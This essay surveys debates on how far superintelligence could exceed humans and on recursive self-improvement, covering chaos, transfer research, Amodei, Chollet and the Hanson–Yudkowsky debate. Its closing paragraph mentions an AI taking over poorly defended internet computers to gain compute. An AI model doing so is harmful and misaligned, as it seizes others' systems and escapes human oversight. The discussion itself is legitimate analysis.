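The fast tutor with a slow pupil is an example of the middle case, because the tutor learns nothing more about the pupil until the next answer arrives.

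Hutter's account also suggests a test in which outsiders record a fast machine society and play the recording back slowly. They could follow it if people are not far below an upper limit on intelligence, but it would stay baffling at any speed if the machines had quality superintelligence, a better kind of thinking. A dog learns nothing about chess from watching a game in slow motion, and Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If universality holds, people should pass the test. Nobody can run it yet, and a recording of one hour of work by a mind a million times faster would last 114 years at human speed, so even someone who could understand everything a superintelligence did would be unable to keep up with it in most practical situations.

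There may also be a limit to intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter's formal intelligence score runs from zero to one, and a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, though better and better programs could approach it. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top but can't rule it out. Even if they were, a tiny lead in score might decide who wins a competition, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

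### Games with a best possible move

A ceiling on how well a task can be done also limits the gap. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways people can be close to that ceiling. The task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well.

An adult who knows tic-tac-toe never loses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against him. In 2007 researchers solved checkers, a much harder game, by working out a strategy that no opponent can beat. Yampolskiy notes that no further improvement is possible once someone has an optimal solution. Chess also has a best strategy in theory, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a computer that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go. In practice, players of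 chess and Go can therefore improve for a very long time.

Other games are so lopsided that skill can't save the weaker side. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of twelve, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player who goes second can always win by leaving eight counters, then four, then none. A ten-year-old who knows this and goes second will beat any superintelligence that plays by the rules. Similarly, a chess player with only a king loses to a competent opponent with a king and queen. Real conflicts can be lopsided too, for example when a general has no army. A superintelligence might avoid such a contest or find a way to change its rules, but that is a different skill from playing it well.

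### Pinball and the weather

The clearest examples of tasks that are too hard come from chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even someone who knows all the rules can't predict far ahead. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) worked through the example of an idealised pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 cm wide.

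Suppose that the ball's path is off by a small distance *e*. Because the disk is round, the ball meets its surface at an angle that is wrong by at least *e*/*R*, and the reflection doubles this to 2*e*/*R*. The ball then travels at least a distance *L* to the next disk, so by the time it arrives the error has grown to at least

(2*L*/*R*) × *e* = 5*e*.

After *N* bounces the error is at least 5^*N* times what it was at the start. If the first error is the width of an atom, about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, it grows like this:

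| Bounces | Error in position (at least) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

By the twelfth bounce the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre might miss the disk altogether. More thinking doesn't help, because the geometry is already simple. Better measurement helps only a little. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a forecaster's predictions would fail at the fourth bounce, and a camera a million times more accurate would delay that only to the twelfth.

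Heninger takes an atom's width as the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows. This is probably too strict for a pinball, because the uncertainty principle allows a heavy object's position to be known much more precisely than a single atom's. But another millionfold improvement in precision would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces, so the exact limit makes little difference to the conclusion.

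Weather is chaotic too. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about ten days, after which past weather for the same place gives a better forecast. A superintelligence could probably extend the ten days somewhat, but each extra day would need a much more accurate picture of the atmosphere. It would have more scope to predict statistics. Climate records show how often it rains at a given time of year, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. AI Impacts, the research group that published both essays, also notes that something about a chaotic system often remains predictable, though it may have little to do with the original question. In some systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

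Chaos puts a firm limit on what a superintelligence could predict, but a much less certain limit on what it could do. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger argues that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently, but his own account of professional pinball suggests otherwise. Good players catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that return it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. A commenter in a forum discussion of the essay says that control usually works this way. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast.

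The same distinction applies to predicting people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. It is an open question whether this makes a whole brain's behaviour unpredictable. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period, and it could not build the exact model of a pupil that an advocate might want for the physics lesson. But a tutor may not need one, because beginners in mechanics tend to make the same few mistakes, and knowing how common each one is would be enough to prepare for most of them.

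### Facts that are missing from the data

Some questions can't be answered from the available evidence. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses the author's three siblings as an example. The first is male and the second is female, but no mind, however intelligent, could tell from this whether the third is male or female. Any set of data supports only a limited set of conclusions, which the author calls its maximum inference.

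The post was partly an answer to Yudkowsky, who claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The author objects that far too many possible universes are consistent with three pictures of an apple. Thinking of a theory does take less evidence than establishing it, but a mind with so little evidence would have countless other hypotheses and little reason to prefer this one.

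Data can also determine a conclusion that would take too long to compute. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, and trying every route would find it. But 25 cities have about 3 × 10²³ routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would take nearly ten million years. Deutsch concedes in his interview that people couldn't solve many such problems within the age of the universe.

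This example also shows how easily someone can set a ceiling too low. The post says that no computer could find the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities. That is true if the computer has to try every route, but mathematicians have used much cleverer methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of stops. No known method can solve some cases, and no amount of intelligence will solve the problems that logicians have proved undecidable. Yampolskiy replies that a machine needn't solve those to count as superintelligent, since plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

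Participants in another forum discussion, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, disagree about how much a superintelligence would have to find out by experiment. One remarks that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle experiments beyond those that establish the laws only save computation. Others answer that the laws describe how things change but not what there is to begin with, so nobody could deduce from them what a dog is. The first participant accepts that a superintelligence would still have to collect data, but thinks it would need far fewer experiments than people do. Both points seem right. Evolution could have gone differently in many ways, so someone has to observe what it produced, but human scientists may be doing this very inefficiently.

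Limits of this kind could stop recursive self-improvement as well as its applications. Ord lists six ceilings where it might level off, roughly from the most distant to the nearest:

1. Intelligence itself has limits. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, would lose some unbalanced games and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
2. Resources are finite. The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
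3. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
4. The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
5. Training data leave out a lot, especially knowledge that people don't put into words.
6. The first AI in the series may have flaws that stop progress before any of these limits.

Ord warns that people who discuss recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an explosion would end only at the first of these ceilings, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion could stop much lower, and two explosions needn't stop at the same level. But the limits on this list aren't necessarily close. Improvements to silicon chips, for example, might run out only after AI is well beyond anything people would call superintelligent.

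### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes these limits in economic terms. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and he expects AI to transform the world. But he suggests that people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence. A marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. A second farm worker may nearly double a field's harvest, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing because by then land is the limiting factor.

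Suppose a research project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow. If a team of AI geniuses cut the thinking to about five weeks, the project would take a little over 13 months. A machine a thousand times faster than the geniuses would save almost all of those five weeks, but the project would still take a year.

In a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such work than 100 million geniuses. He said the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but the real world has many other limits. Scientists have to try things, and medicines have to get through regulation.

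Amodei's own forecast suggests that he doesn't think these limits are very tight. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. If some fraction of the original time can't be shortened, the overall speed-up can't exceed one divided by that fraction, so a tenfold speed-up requires that fraction to be at most a tenth. He also expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, although he regards physical laws as absolute.

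Some of his limits are also choices. He told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go off to Mars and build its own factories and society. In his view, progress has a maximum rate if people want it to happen humanely. Trials and consent are good reasons to go slower, but a machine that ignored them would not face the same limit. These limits therefore apply to what a well-governed superintelligence would do, rather than to everything a superintelligence could do.

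The main objection to Amodei is that the time he treats as fixed could be shortened. A participant in the discussion calls his view extremely overconfident, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from the data and experiments available today. A writer in another discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, similarly asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. In the invented project, a cleverer scientist might find an experiment that takes a month, or notice that someone else's old results already answer the question.

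For example, Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse by studying observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. But he needed them to be unusually accurate, because the discrepancy that led him to reject his best earlier model was only a small fraction of a degree. Even a superintelligence could not have detected it in older, cruder observations.

The objection is a good reason not to assume that current data are nearly exhausted, but it isn't evidence that they contain any particular discovery, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who expects such a discovery would have to explain why the necessary facts are likely to be in the data already, or how a machine would get them quickly.

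### Which fields are bounded

Universality limits the gap in the fewest fields. If it is true, a superintelligence will never find an explanation that people couldn't eventually follow. That would matter a great deal to a scientist with years to study a machine's discovery, but it would help little in a war, a financial market or any other contest where the faster side acts first. Nobody has shown that the human ability to explain is the highest kind there is, so it would be unwise to rely on even this limited claim.

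The limits set by the tasks themselves are better established, but each covers only part of a field. They are lowest for solved games and detailed long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. Mathematics and software design seem to leave much more room for improvement, since much of the work needs no slow experiments. Some problems in both are undecidable or intractable, but a better mind could have an enormous number of others to solve. Medicine is in between. A machine might propose a hundred promising drugs in an afternoon, but their long-term effects could still take years to observe, unless some quicker measurement reliably predicts them.

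Introductory mechanics is unusual because almost none of these limits matters much. The physics is known and the problems are easy to compute, so the tutor doesn't need new experiments or long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. If universality is true, the adult can learn the subject. How long that takes is uncertain and depends on how knowledge gets from one mind into another.

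## The case that limits on skill transfer persist

People who doubt that a superintelligence would excel in every field, or could pass its skills on quickly, rely mostly on research on humans. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how much practice at one task improves performance at another, and they usually find that the benefit is limited. Some sceptics expect machines to have the same trouble, although many of the reasons people learn slowly don't apply to programs.

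### Practice that doesn't spread

Schools once taught Latin partly because they believed it trained the mind for everything else. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested a modest version of this idea. They had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and after on similar tasks, such as marking misspelled words. In another experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their estimates of other shapes generally improved less than their estimates of rectangles.

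The opening paper of the series, Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), had only six subjects, but psychologists still use its conclusion that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two have elements in common. For example, someone who notices that he always underestimates the area of rectangles can raise his estimates for circles too.

Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, between closely related tasks such as driving two different models of car, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as chess and school mathematics. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then took tests of other abilities. The effect sizes below are the differences between the trained and untrained groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

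| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.34 would lift an average child to about the 63rd percentile of the untrained group, a worthwhile gain. But the size of the effect depends heavily on what the untrained children did. Passive control groups carried on as usual, while active ones took up another new activity, which gave them the same excitement and reason to expect improvement as the trained children. Against active controls, the benefits of music and working-memory training almost vanished. Near transfer survived, with working-memory training still improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

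Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests. Sala and Gobet think this is because clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Strong players know tens of thousands of typical arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge doesn't help them with algebra.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses with a total of 21,968 participants, including studies of adults and video games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to zero when they counted only studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias, which arises because positive results are published more often than negative ones. The effects of different types of training varied no more than chance would produce.

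Some researchers dispute the result for music. According to *Cognitive enrichment through art*, only a third of the studies in one of Sala and Gobet's meta-analyses were randomised trials of learning an instrument. Román-Caballero and colleagues studied children who learned an instrument and found an effect size of 0.26. Literacy and short-term memory improved, but mathematics and general intelligence did not.

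A large American trial is a more direct challenge. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed an experiment with 30 schools and 2,870 children. Schools chosen at random taught a three-year reading programme built around science and social studies, while the other schools taught only its final year. Fourteen months after the programme ended, children who had taken all of it scored higher in mathematics. Better reading accounted for about half of the gain. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, so children who read better could solve more of them. That half of the gain fits Thorndike and Woodworth's rule, since the two subjects had reading in common, but the other half still needs an explanation.

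Even common elements don't guarantee transfer. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them did complex arithmetic at work, but they couldn't solve equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form that schools use. Pupils at nearby schools had the opposite trouble. Only 1% solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Similarly, an adult who has passed a mechanics exam might be unable to use mechanics to repair a pump.

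All of these studies measure what practice does to a given brain, so they don't show that ability itself is narrow. Sala and Gobet note that general cognitive ability predicts success both at school and at work. People who reason better tend to do better at many things, even though chess lessons won't make anyone reason better. An advocate can therefore accept every null result and reply that engineers would build a machine with better general ability, rather than try to produce that ability through practice at one skill. The research does count against a narrower hope, that a machine that became superb at designing AI systems would also become superb at physics, or at teaching physics, through that practice alone.

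### Caplan on schools and clever people

The economist Bryan Caplan applies this research to schools in *The Case Against Education*. Isegoria's *Students learn only the material you specifically teach them…if you're lucky* (2026) reprints his description of a classic experiment with two puzzles. In the first, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on any road to it, so he sends small groups down several roads at once. In the second, a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy healthy tissue, so the solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

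About 10% of people find this solution without hearing about the general, and about 30% find it after hearing about him. If the experimenter tells them to use the first story to solve the second problem, the figure rises to about 75%. Many people evidently understood the story well enough to use it but didn't think to do so. A tutor could supply the hint, but the pupil would need the tutor again for the next problem. A machine that compared every new problem with every solution it had stored might not have this weakness.

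Caplan also cites tests of informal reasoning on which fourth-year university students did no better than first-years. Undergraduates in psychology and social science became much better at statistical reasoning, which their courses require, but not at reasoning about "if … then" statements. He concludes that schools mostly teach what is on the syllabus and do little to improve thinking in general.

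This may be too bleak, since a meta-analysis of over 600,000 participants, described in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, found that an extra year of education raises cognitive ability by roughly one to five IQ points. The gains seem to shrink with age. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the estimates as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education, but treats the last as doubtful. Higher scores could also reflect particular skills that the tests happen to use. Even if they don't, five points for a year of school is only a third of a standard deviation. Education may well make people somewhat better learners, but nobody has found a form of it that sets off rapid growth in the ability to learn.

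In a post on Econlib (2013), Caplan gave two reasons to doubt recursive self-improvement itself:

- Clever people don't make themselves cleverer. Adults with high IQs typically stay about as intelligent as they were, even if they devote their careers to studying intelligence.
- Self-reinforcing processes level off. Even if a mind could improve itself repeatedly, he would expect each gain to be smaller than the one before.

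Several readers responded to Caplan's first point by arguing that people have no good way to modify their brains, while a machine with access to its own code does. People use what little control they have, for example by protecting their children from lead poisoning. An intelligence researcher who could make a thousand copies of his own brain, try a different change on each and keep the best would be in a much better position than any researcher Caplan has observed.

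An AI that can edit its own program may not know what to change. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post by another sceptic, objects that modern AI systems consist of enormous tables of numbers that nobody understands, and that these may be no easier to improve than brains. It adds that a machine's failed experiments on itself could be fatal, though the machine could avoid that danger by experimenting on a copy. The difficulty of understanding the numbers is more serious, but developers already get around some of it. They can produce better systems by changing the training process, even though they can't read the numbers that result.

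Caplan's second point is probably true, but, as with the ceilings that Ord lists, growth may not level off until late. A bacterium whose descendants double in number every half-hour will have about a billion descendants after 15 hours. The colony stops growing when the food runs out, but it may already have made someone ill by then. One of Caplan's readers raised the same objection about self-improvement.

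Caplan falls back on saying that he will believe in superintelligence when he sees it. Another reader asked whether he would have said the same about the first atomic bomb. With this rule, he would have been right to doubt most predictions of strange technology but badly wrong about the bomb.

### The pupil's side of the lesson

A teacher can explain Newton's second law clearly in five minutes, and the pupil may follow every word. A week later he may be unable to solve a problem with it. The sceptical argument about transfer between minds starts from this ordinary experience:

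1. A teacher supplies explanations, problems and corrections.
2. The pupil has acquired a skill only when he can remember what he learned and apply it to new problems without the teacher.
3. That requires changes in his own brain, which take practice, and forgetting undoes some of them.
4. How much he gains from a given exercise depends on his brain, and a more intelligent teacher doesn't alter his brain.
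5. So once the teaching is good, better teaching makes little difference to how long he takes.

Caplan's account of schooling supports step 2. Graduates have to recognise that an old lesson applies years later, in a setting quite unlike a classroom, without a teacher to tell them. If some master skill made people better at everything else, a superintelligence could teach it first and make the rest of a pupil's education much faster. Gobet and Sala's null results on far transfer suggest that none of the usual candidates is such a skill.

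The argument is weakest at the move from step 4 to step 5, because of the advocate's reply about wasted practice. The teacher chooses the exercises, so sceptics need to estimate how many a better teacher could leave out. Researchers have measured learning rates and the effects of tutoring, which helps with that estimate.

The history of literacy gives the advocate some support. For most of history few people could read, but this didn't reflect a limit of the human brain, because schools in many countries have since taught nearly everyone to read. *Limits to Learning*, though sceptical about superintelligence, concludes that human brains probably have more unused potential and that better training methods could release it. A superintelligence would be a good candidate to find those methods. But literacy spread largely because more children spent years at school, and teaching one child to read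 in a hundredth of the time would be a different achievement.

The same goes for physics. If a superintelligent tutor cut the hypothetical 400-hour mechanics course to four hours, the pupil could do 40 problems at ten an hour, with no time for explanations. Perhaps 40 perfectly chosen problems would be enough, but nobody has taught mechanics to an ordinary adult in anything like that way.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

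François Chollet extended the sceptical case to machines in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argued that no intelligence is truly general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. In his view, the human brain is specialised in being human, and a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

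Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and people don't live in one of those. He made the point with coins. Suppose that a coin has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times. Laplace's rule of succession, an old result in probability, estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

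After four heads and no tails, this gives 5/6. The rule assumes nothing about which way the coin is biased, so it can learn any fixed bias. Compare it with a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73%, and with a person who can also spot repeating patterns. After a few hundred tosses, they would give roughly these chances of heads:

| | Coin biased 73% to heads | Coin biased 7% to heads | Repeating pattern: heads, tails, tails |
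|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 7% | 33% |
| Person | 73% | 7% | Near 0% or 100%, depending on the toss |

Each predictor handles everything the one above it handles, and more. The theorem assumes that every sequence of tosses is equally likely, and in that case none of them would beat chance. But in a world with patterns, it makes sense to call the person more general than Laplace's rule, and a machine could be more general than the person.

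Yudkowsky gives a similar answer about the octopus. People at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to fly aircraft. He grants that any mind needs some experience of a new situation, but that doesn't mean it needs a lot. A machine might learn in three days what takes a person three decades.

Chollet's later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is easier to defend. It measures intelligence by learning efficiency and still ties it to a range of tasks, but it proposes human intelligence as the benchmark for general AI. It also warns that unlimited experience can produce great skill with hardly any ability to generalise, which is a useful check on Yudkowsky's favourite example, AlphaGo Zero. This DeepMind program surpassed all human play at Go after three days of games against itself, but it played an enormous number of games to reach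 that level.

Chollet also argued in the 2017 essay that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language with a few thousand words and never learned to read. People with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world or solve problems in proportion to their scores. Chollet wrote that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one alone, just as no single person can.

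Yudkowsky's main reply is that all human minds are close together on the scale of intelligence, so the best of them are a poor guide to what other minds could do. Like Good, he thinks people combine their abilities badly because they have to communicate through speech. For example, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum and were led by four strong young players. Children also have to learn skills from scratch, while a program could copy them.

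AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that one system working alone can't outdo what a whole culture has learned. It is much weaker evidence about physics or AI research, because a Go program can generate its own games and determine with certainty who won each one. The Kasparov game shows that a crowd of players performs below the combined ability of its members, but Kasparov had learned chess from the same culture they had, so the game is little evidence of how he would have done without one.

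Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the speed of progress. Chollet held that civilisation already improves itself recursively, yet scientific progress has been linear. Yudkowsky partly agreed about recent science, where he blamed bureaucracy, but thought the claim absurd when applied to the world economy. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

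The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals have great influence. But he rejected the claim that progress is linear, because scientists keep using their discoveries to build better tools for discovery. He added that a large and fast enough simulated population of average humans would speed up science. So even if ability lies mostly in civilisation rather than in individual brains, as Chollet argues, someone could try to run a faster civilisation.

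### Whether machines must learn field by field

*Limits to Learning* bases a more detailed argument on *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by Joseph Henrich, who studies how people learn from one another's cultures. The post argues that people outdo other apes because they copy what earlier generations found out by trial and error, and that they do badly without this knowledge. Many European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know what the Inuit knew about building igloos, hunting local animals and making warm clothes. The Romans, who were no less intelligent than people today, never developed a number system as convenient as the Hindu-Arabic one.

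The author infers from this that a machine would also depend on knowledge that somebody has to gather. A larger AI model gets more out of the same data, but with diminishing returns, and thinking faster has much the same effect as being larger. A program can produce its own data in games like Go, but elsewhere someone has to try things in the world and mostly fail. The author asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next 50 years.

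The Arctic example is persuasive about knowledge, but the author also claims that humans and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual intelligence, and that chimpanzees could in principle learn to read and write if someone found the right method. A commenter objected that people differ greatly in how well they copy and reuse ideas, and that learning fast is part of intelligence. Another objection is that if a talent for copying took humans so far beyond other apes, machines should go further still, since they can copy far more exactly than people can. The author partly accepts this. He doubts that any single AI could threaten humanity but warns that a large group of easily duplicated AIs could develop a culture of their own.

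David Hugh-Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). His argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but can't fully write down. Lawyers, plumbers and managers all rely on it. An AI system can learn what people have written about plumbing, but to become a good plumber it may have to do the work and find out whether it succeeded. Nobody knows how well tacit knowledge carries over from one job to another, or even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol. People spend years specialising, so Hugh-Jones expects AI to master one field after another in a "slow grind". He thinks this could be true even of a machine with more raw intelligence than any human.

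The inference from people to machines is the least certain part of this argument. Chess masters' knowledge doesn't help them with algebra because it is about chess positions, but an AI system might store what it learns in a more general form, or in an even narrower one. Tests on current systems are a better way to find out than experiments on children.

Even if Hugh-Jones is right about transfer, machines wouldn't have to learn skills "one after another". Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each takes five years of practice. One person would need 5,000 years to learn them all. A thousand copies of a machine that learned no faster than a person could each learn a different occupation and finish in five years. Developers could then copy each specialist as often as they liked. Copying wouldn't combine the specialists into a single mind, and doing that might be hard, but an employer who wanted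 a good lawyer and a good plumber could use two separate specialists.

The five years might also shrink, though by very different amounts in different occupations. A machine learning to write software can run each attempt and see the result in seconds, while one learning to manage a forest has to wait for the trees to grow, unless an accurate enough simulation is available. In jobs that involve other people, such as negotiation or teaching, the machine can practise only as fast as they respond.

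## The early debates on recursive self-improvement

Sceptics such as Hugh-Jones expect AI to master one field after another because somebody has to gather the knowledge each field needs. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. Most of today's positions on how far and how fast AI could surpass people go back to that debate, and some are older.

### From Solomonoff to Hanson's first criticism

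Good's argument left open how long an intelligence explosion would take. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, tried to estimate this in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He supposed that computer scientists steadily increase the computing power that a dollar buys, and that machines as capable as the scientists then join them. Each increase lets the same money run more machine researchers, who produce the next increase sooner. In his model, growth becomes infinite on a definite date, which he called the "infinity point", but he expected physical or other limits to intervene first. Yudkowsky's 1996 sum of two years, one year, six months and so on also leads to infinite growth in a finite time.

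Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea famous with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Hanson criticised Vinge's essay in an online symposium in 1998. He objected that designers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder than the last, and a cleverer designer might only keep pace with the growing difficulty. He still expected machines to change a lot. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, written the same year, he modelled an economy in which computers take over human jobs as they get cheaper, and found that growth could become ten or more times faster. In his model,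 this faster growth occurs across the whole economy rather than inside one machine.

### Engelbart as a test case

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their main debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to LessWrong, they met for a live sequel in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion that is very fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, meaning that it happens inside one AI system while the rest of the world stays much the same. The resulting system could do in a short time what would take human engineers decades.

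Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret, uses each to speed up the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

In his view, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what computers, the most powerful invention of his century, could do earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. Yet the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at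 improving the tools themselves. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a good tool takes a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. If that was why UberTool's plan failed for Engelbart, he asked, why should it work for a small team with an AI?

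Yudkowsky recalled that his first reaction to the comparison was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He thought a mouse and a self-improving AI differed in what they could improve.

### Improving the thing that improves

Yudkowsky described evolution, human thought and AI as forms of optimisation, by which he meant a search that finds rare good designs among a huge number of bad ones. Anyone who jumbled a car's parts at random would almost never end up with something that could travel. When an engineer designs a bridge, he said, several layers of optimisation lie behind the result:

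1. Evolution designed the engineer's brain.
2. The brain's circuits do the thinking, mostly out of the engineer's sight.
3. Methods such as science and mathematics guide the thinking.
4. Earlier thinking produced knowledge, for example about gravity and steel.
5. The engineer uses all of this to design the bridge.

Improvements near the top of the list affect everything below them, but results at the bottom rarely change the top. Cats are far more complicated than the mutation and selection that produced them, but they did not change how evolution works. Sexual reproduction was an exception, because it added a new way to combine genes.

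Human culture builds up complexity much faster than evolution. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution takes millions of years to produce a complex design. Farming supported many more people, and its surpluses allowed some of them to specialise. Writing preserved what they learned. But the brain stayed much the same, and the first person to discover Bayes's theorem could not rewrite his brain to reason by it.

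An AI that understood its own code could use its work at the bottom of the list to improve what is at the top. Suppose someone asks it to find a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and become better at solving the next problem.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year yields $300 over 30 years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests it at the same rate, the gain is about $1,645. In symbols, the first process is *y* = *mt*, which grows in a straight line, while the second is

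d*y*/d*t* = *my*,

which grows exponentially. He thought that human knowledge and technology were already growing roughly exponentially even though brains had stayed the same. If the growth also improved the thinker, it should be faster still. He did not believe that anyone could use such equations to predict the course of a real AI.

### Flatline or foom

Yudkowsky used an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, to show that feedback alone is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The compiler could optimise itself, but the gains would soon shrink, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky calculated that if the first run made the compiler 20% faster, the total gain would level off at 25%.

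Eurisko, a program built by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat in the 1980s, got closer. It was designed to discover useful rules of thumb and could also revise them, including the rules it used for making revisions. It became champion of a space-war game called Traveller without ever having played a human. But it, too, eventually ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that solves many problems at once, as calculus did for physics.

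He borrowed the number *k* from nuclear physics to distinguish a process that dies out from one that takes off. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For an AI, it would be roughly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Over 10,000 rounds of fission, a *k* of 1.0006 multiplies the number of neutrons by about 400, while a *k* of 0.9994 divides it by about 400.

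Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI either to "flatline" or to "foom". A gentle rise that people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He also listed events that could push an AI over the threshold, such as discovering a powerful idea or suddenly getting ten thousand times as much computing power by renting it or taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

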